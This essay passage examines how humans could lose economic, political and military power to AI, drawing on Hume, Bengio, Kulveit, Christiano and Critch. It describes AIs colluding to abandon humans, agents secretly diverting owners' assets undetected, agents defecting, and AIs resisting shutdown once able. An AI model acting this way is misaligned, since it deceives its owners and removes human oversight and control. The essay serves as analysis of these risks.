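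Later systems could be more or less restrained. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding results, which might weaken the habits they picked up from human writing or might leave them intact. The restraint in Touchent's experiment depended on the language the model reasoned in, so it is probably not robust to much heavier training. Developers can also deliberately train for restraint, and the gap between Claude Opus and the models that nearly always launched suggests that such choices already matter.

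Better planners should make fewer mistakes that hurt themselves, such as draining their own energy reserve or buying from the first seller who answers. But the stronger model's advantage in haggling and the king's large final helping benefited the agents that had them, so better planners have no reason to give them up. A more capable king would stop ruining the pool, but its subjects would still get only what it chose to leave them.

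## What happens as humans lose economic and military weight

A subject who gets only what a king chooses to leave is in much the same position as the weaker party in an argument the Scottish philosopher David Hume made in 1751. *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, argues that rules about property and fair dealing have merit only because they are useful. If nature gave everyone all they could want, nobody would need to own anything and the rules would be pointless. Hume thought they would be equally pointless between parties of very unequal strength.

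Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we treated them. We would owe them gentle treatment out of compassion, but not justice, and they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. Annette Baier's *Hume on Resentment* points out that Hume describes this relationship in words that seem to belong to a society, such as command, possession and tenure, while denying that it is one. A world run by AIs might look just as orderly, but humans with valid deeds to their land could still depend on stronger actors choosing not to take it.

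Hume's own examples suggest that gentle treatment by the strong is a poor substitute for rights. He wrote that Europeans had felt so superior to Native Americans that they abandoned the restraints of justice and even of humanity. He also thought that men, if united, had enough force to deny women all property, but that women could commonly break up this alliance by winning over some of the men. A weak party may therefore be safe if it has allies among the strong.

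### Agreements between unequals

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier bases morality on the rules self-interested people would accept because each gains when everyone keeps them. Suppose two people can produce 60 and 20 separately but 100 together. Cooperation adds 20, and Gauthier's bargaining rule gives each of them half of that gain, leaving them with 70 and 30. If the weaker person could produce nothing alone and added nothing to the stronger one's output, the two would have no gain to divide and no reason to make an agreement. Gauthier accepted that animals and some people with severe disabilities fall outside a morality of this kind. He ruled out bargaining from gains made by force, but that protects only people the strong want to bargain with.

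Many philosophers reject this view of justice. John Rawls denied that giving people what their threats can win them is a conception of justice. Brian Barry argued that just rules are those people could reasonably accept whatever their bargaining power. Allen Buchanan added that who can contribute depends partly on which form of cooperation a society chooses. A family that plays bridge instead of a simpler card game leaves out its youngest children. Similarly, an economy in which companies must settle contracts within milliseconds would exclude humans partly because someone had designed it that way.

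These replies are about what the strong owe the weak, and a misaligned AI could understand them without caring. Peter Vanderschraaf shows how self-interest can sustain protection for the weak with less goodwill. In a long relationship, the strong may support the weak because any who stopped would lose the cooperation of the others. Suppose two AIs each gain 10 a year by working together, and each gives up 1 a year to support humans. If each would stop working with a partner that abandoned the humans, neither would give up 10 to save 1. But both AIs would be better off by 1 if they agreed to abandon the humans together, and that arrangement would be just as stable, so self-interest doesn't guarantee that the weak will be protected.

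Recent work on AI repeats the predictive half of Hume's argument. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) accept that humans could strike a mutually beneficial deal with an AI that wants to preserve itself but is too weak to overpower them. They expect the deal to last only until the AI can take over. Nuclear deterrence would fail in the same way if one country found a near-certain way to destroy the other first.

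They also compare humans to a native species facing an invasive one. A predator needs its prey, whereas an invader competes for the same place in the ecosystem, and developers design AIs to do what humans now do. The comparison omits that prey can recover because predators starve when it becomes scarce. Predators seldom hold back out of foresight. An AI that ran on electricity would not starve when humans did, so humans would lack even that protection.

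Bengio and colleagues conclude that developers should not build superintelligent agents until they can make them safe by design. They propose a "Scientist AI" instead, which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. Humans would not have to bargain with powerful AI agents. But this works only if everyone accepts the limit, and Bengio and colleagues concede that companies and countries are under strong pressure to build agents.

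### Why states and companies need people

Humans could also lose their bargaining power without any AI attacking them or planning to. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and these institutions can't function without people. The researchers think the second influence is less visible but may be more important.

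In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour. Companies grow coffee for people because people have wages to spend on it. If AIs did the work, wages would shrink, and companies would have more reason to serve whoever had the money instead. Companies that kept humans in charge of every decision would lose business to those that didn't. Young people and employers would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace, which would make human work less useful even before AI replaced it.

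Governments need people as taxpayers. Suppose a government collects 100 a year, of which 80 depends on human work, and protesters demand free elections. Giving in would cost the rulers 10 in lost privileges. Repression would cost 5 for extra police and another 24 in lost revenue, because people would produce 30 per cent less. The total of 29 is more than 10, so the rulers hold the elections. If AI companies later supply 90 of the 100, repression costs only 5 + 3 = 8, which is less than 10, so the rulers send in the police.

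Governments also need people as soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because some officers would not attack the Russian parliament. Even a totalitarian state has to keep its own security forces loyal. AI-run weapons and surveillance would remove this limit on a government's power if they obeyed whoever was in charge, and they could help it stop a revolt before it began.

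A healthy government could correct a bad economy, and an alert public could correct a bad government, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence can spread among the three just as easily. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public attitudes. Companies that profited from replacing workers could do the same, and the resulting laws would bring them more profit to spend on influencing later laws and attitudes.

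Changes in culture could also weaken human influence. In the past, an idea that ruined the people who believed it tended to disappear with them. AIs that wrote, recommended and repeated ideas to one another could keep such an idea alive without human believers. They could also test many versions of a message to find the one people were least able to resist. People might then vote freely for policies that reduced their own influence.

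A government could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But people would then depend for money on a government that no longer needed their taxes. They would keep their standard of living only if they could still control the government by other means.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power from an absolute one. In a relative loss, people might be richer than ever but own a shrinking share of the economy and have little say in its direction. In an absolute loss, they could no longer afford land, energy or food. A relative loss would not necessarily lead to an absolute one, but it would already fail part of the test of human security because people would lose their say.

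*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while humans gradually lose power. But as people lose their jobs and influence, strikes, sabotage or a collapse in demand could slow investment in AI while AI still depends on human workers. A slowdown would give people a chance to change course, though a damaged economy could also make governments more willing to rely on AI.

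### What resource-rich states show

Some writers call this danger the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, some researchers' finding that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have worse governments and poorer citizens. A government funded by oil has less reason to educate its people or listen to them, and the same would be true of one funded by taxes on AI companies. This could happen without misaligned AI, because perfectly obedient systems would give their owners the same reason to neglect everyone else.

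The resource curse could be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies, and rulers who expect the oil to run out have a reason to develop other industries. AI could do that work itself, and it would not run out.

Researchers disagree about how strong the resource curse is. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo criticise earlier studies for comparing countries over short periods, which makes it hard to separate the effect of oil from lasting differences in history or culture. They followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy.

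Causation can also run in the other direction. *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), from New York University's Development Research Institute, describes work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who argue that conflict and bad institutions make countries dependent on resources. Suppose a country earns 10 from oil and 90 from everything else. If a civil war reduces the 90 to 10, oil rises from a tenth of the economy to half, even though the country earns no more from oil than before. A researcher who measured dependence by oil's share of the economy might then wrongly conclude that oil caused the war.

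But newer work with the same data gives the mechanism some support. In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross agree that there may have been no oil curse before the 1970s, but they find a pronounced one since about 1980. They attribute the change to governments in developing countries gaining control of oil profits in the 1970s, after much of the money had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, oil wealth became a political danger when it gave rulers an income of their own. The comparable danger with AI would depend on who collected the profits as well as how large they were.

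This evidence is about whether authoritarian countries become democratic, so we can infer little from it about whether an established democracy would decay. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and it now has a public investment fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Its example is encouraging for countries that already have good institutions, but Norway still relies on its people for most of its work and all of its policing.

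Authoritarian oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths in early childhood fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did during a long rebellion in the south. Oman's rulers had to care what their subjects might do, which is close to Hume's point about resentment. AI-run security forces could free later rulers from that concern.

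### Owning without working

Optimists reply that humans don't need to be useful if they own enough and have AI agents that serve them faithfully. The usual form of this idea comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He considers the assumption that if an unaligned AI could gain influence over the long-run future in some way, a group of humans with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much. The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a winning strategy in certain games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy.

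Suppose humans control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent. Humans could divide into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI, and each group's AI could copy any strategy that worked. By symmetry, humans should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence. They could put off deciding how to use it by accumulating money, computing power and other resources that are useful for almost any purpose. Christiano offers this as an assumption to use in arguments and a condition that researchers could try to bring about, not as an established fact.

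Shares stay steady only if human wealth grows as fast as everyone else's. Suppose humans start with 90 per cent of all assets, and these grow by 15 per cent a year after everything humans consume. Other owners, such as AIs with property rights, start with 10 per cent, which grows by 20 per cent a year. Human wealth is nine times theirs at first, and the two become equal after

ln 9 / ln(1.20/1.15) ≈ 52 years.

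The human share is about 76 per cent after 25 years and 11 per cent after 100. When the human and AI shares are equal, humans are more than 1,300 times as rich as at the start, so they would lose relative power without becoming poor. Growth at these rates could hardly continue for so long, but slower growth with a similar gap between the rates would produce much the same shift.

| Change to the example | Years until humans own half |
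|---|---|
| No change | 52 |
| Human assets grow by 19 per cent a year | 263 |
| Human assets grow by 10 per cent a year | 25 |
| Humans start with 99 per cent of all assets | 108 |
| Humans start with 60 per cent | 10 |
| A disaster destroys half of human assets at the start | 35 |
| Human owners' agents pass 2 per cent of human assets to others each year | 18 |
| A yearly levy transfers 1 per cent of other owners' assets to humans | 78 |
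| Both groups' assets grow at the same rate | never |

With the 1 per cent levy, the human share eventually settles at 24 per cent. A levy of 3.75 per cent would keep it at 90 per cent from the start. Diversion by agents does so much damage because humans begin with nearly everything, and 2 per cent of their assets adds a lot to what the others own.

The human share of wealth also depends heavily on why human wealth grows more slowly. If both groups earn 20 per cent a year and the gap in growth comes only from human consumption, humans with assets of 90 units consume 4.5 in the first year. If they go on consuming 4.5 a year, their share never falls below 87 per cent, or about 86 per cent if their consumption grows by 5 per cent a year. Keeping humans alive and comfortable would therefore be a small burden in a fast-growing economy. The human share would collapse only if people kept spending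 a fixed fraction of their growing wealth or earned lower returns than others.

Lower returns for human owners are a real possibility. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its initial wealth. This didn't require anyone to take the landowners' property, because the new fortunes came from other assets. A landowner with an excellent adviser could have sold some land and bought railway shares, and loyal AI agents are supposed to advise every human owner that well. But the human share of wealth could still shrink if AIs owned the best new businesses and did not sell shares in them.

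### Whether owners could keep control

A human owner would have trouble knowing whether an agent was doing its job. Suppose an agent secretly diverts 2 per cent of the owner's assets each year, which lowers the average return from 15 per cent to 12.7. If returns normally vary by about 10 percentage points from year to year, an owner who compared average returns would need about 75 years of records to be reasonably sure that something was wrong. If all the agents did this, humans would by then own only about 2 per cent of everything. Owners could also inspect accounts and hire other AIs to check them, but they would then need to know whether those AIs were honest.

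In the discussion that followed Christiano's essay, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued that an agent that respects its owner's short-term wishes will also carry out the owner's mistakes, a handicap that an unaligned competitor does not have. Christiano replied that owners could give broad instructions, such as to make money and keep it under their control, which would let the agent use strategies they would never have thought of. This answers much of the objection about competitiveness, but the broader the instruction, the less the owner can check. Christiano also worries that some people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

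Ownership also depends on laws that somebody has to enforce. A levy on AI wealth could stop the human share from shrinking, but a government could just as well tax humans to subsidise AI companies. If the police, courts and tax offices ran on AIs that no longer took orders from elected officials, humans could have all the votes and still change only who held office. Millions of small shareholders would likewise have a formal right to give orders but no force of their own to back it up.

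Governments could act before humans faced extinction. They already regulate companies and fight wars over much less serious matters, and loyal AI advisers could warn them that they were losing control. A few large countries now have most of the power needed to enforce an agreement among themselves, and they could accept considerable losses and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. This is a good reason to doubt that humans would drift into extinction despite having loyal advisers. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they would slowly lose influence, because officials may not agree on when the loss has become serious, and some of them would gain from it.

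### When competition removes the humans

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks competition could push humans aside even if no single person or AI intended it. His post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes processes that tend to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. In a harmless example, people walking to a restaurant may change places or briefly wander off, but the group still gets there.

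Critch's main story begins with software that helps managers run their companies. Companies that automate more of their decisions work faster, and the rest have to do the same. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing then trade mostly with one another, until they can operate without any outside supplier. Critch calls this network a "production web". Human workers leave with generous retirement packages and goods become very cheap, so few people complain. Regulators can't keep track of what the companies are doing, and even company boards are unsure whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. Eventually the network uses up or ruins things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

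Critch tells several versions of the story to show that the details hardly matter. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. In a much faster version, three networks of automated factories spread across the Earth. They avoid conflict with each other by agreeing to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors, but humans still die out.

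A small example shows why sensible boards might give up control to AI. Suppose two companies each earn 10 while their boards approve every major decision. If one lets its AI act without approval, it earns 12 and the other earns 4. If both do so, each earns 7. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and both boards would prefer a rule that made them keep control.

However, the example doesn't explain why the companies would stop working for their shareholders. An AI that served its owners well could reinvest nearly all its profits, keep pace with its rivals and still buy its owners clean water when water became scarce. If it let them die instead, its goals must have been flawed, so competition can't be the whole explanation. Critch partly concedes this, since in his story the companies' true objectives come from training and nobody fully understands them.

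His account is more convincing if loyalty comes in degrees and small losses add up. Suppose each decision that an AI makes without approval leaves humans with 99.99 per cent of the influence they had before. After 10,000 such decisions they have 37 per cent of it, and after 50,000 less than 1 per cent, though no single decision would alarm a board. The calculation assumes that every error reduces human influence and that nobody corrects any of them. Even occasional reviews might therefore prevent the loss, unless the board has given them up to save time.

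Competition displaces humans faster when their involvement costs more. If keeping humans in charge lowers the growth of their assets by one percentage point instead of five, their majority in the table above lasts about five times as long, which leaves much more time to agree on common rules. Research that makes human oversight cheaper and agreements that oblige every company to pay for it therefore both help slow this displacement.

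In a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch estimates a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of the risk falling between 2030 and 2040. This figure is a personal judgement and cannot be derived from his stories or from the models of wealth shares. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could lead to extinction but give no probability.

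### Whom loyal agents would protect

The two sides overlap. Kulveit and colleagues' remedies include AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and keep up with the competition, and Christiano's assumption depends on much the same thing. Both would give humans who were weak themselves a powerful ally, as in Hume's remark about women who won over some of the men.

With such allies, humans would no longer resemble Hume's helpless creatures in their dealings with outsiders. If an AI robbed a human, the human's agents could fight back or refuse to trade with it. A balance of power could protect humans, but only as long as their agents stayed loyal. Suppose those agents hold 60 per cent of all military power and other AIs hold 40 per cent. If agents with a third of their side's power defect, the opposing side will hold 60 per cent.

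Ordinary incentives would not be enough to keep humans' AI agents loyal. An agent that worked only for pay could leave for a richer employer once the human share of wealth had fallen. An agent that obeyed only for fear of being shut down would have less reason to obey once it could protect itself from shutdown. Trade and mutual checks could restrain other AIs on humans' behalf, but humans would still be weaker than their own agents. Those agents would have to want to serve humans, or at least to keep their promises even when they could gain by breaking them.

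The optimistic reply therefore depends on the agents' values, though the values required might be narrower than a general love of humanity. A guard who cares only about doing the job well can still protect someone. But an agent that cared only about its owner's orders would protect only that owner. It might help a few rich people take everything from the rest, and neither the agent nor the rich would need the work of the people they robbed. Someone with no property and no agent would have to rely on the generosity of owners, on a government that still answered to its citizens, or on AIs that refused to carry out such orders.
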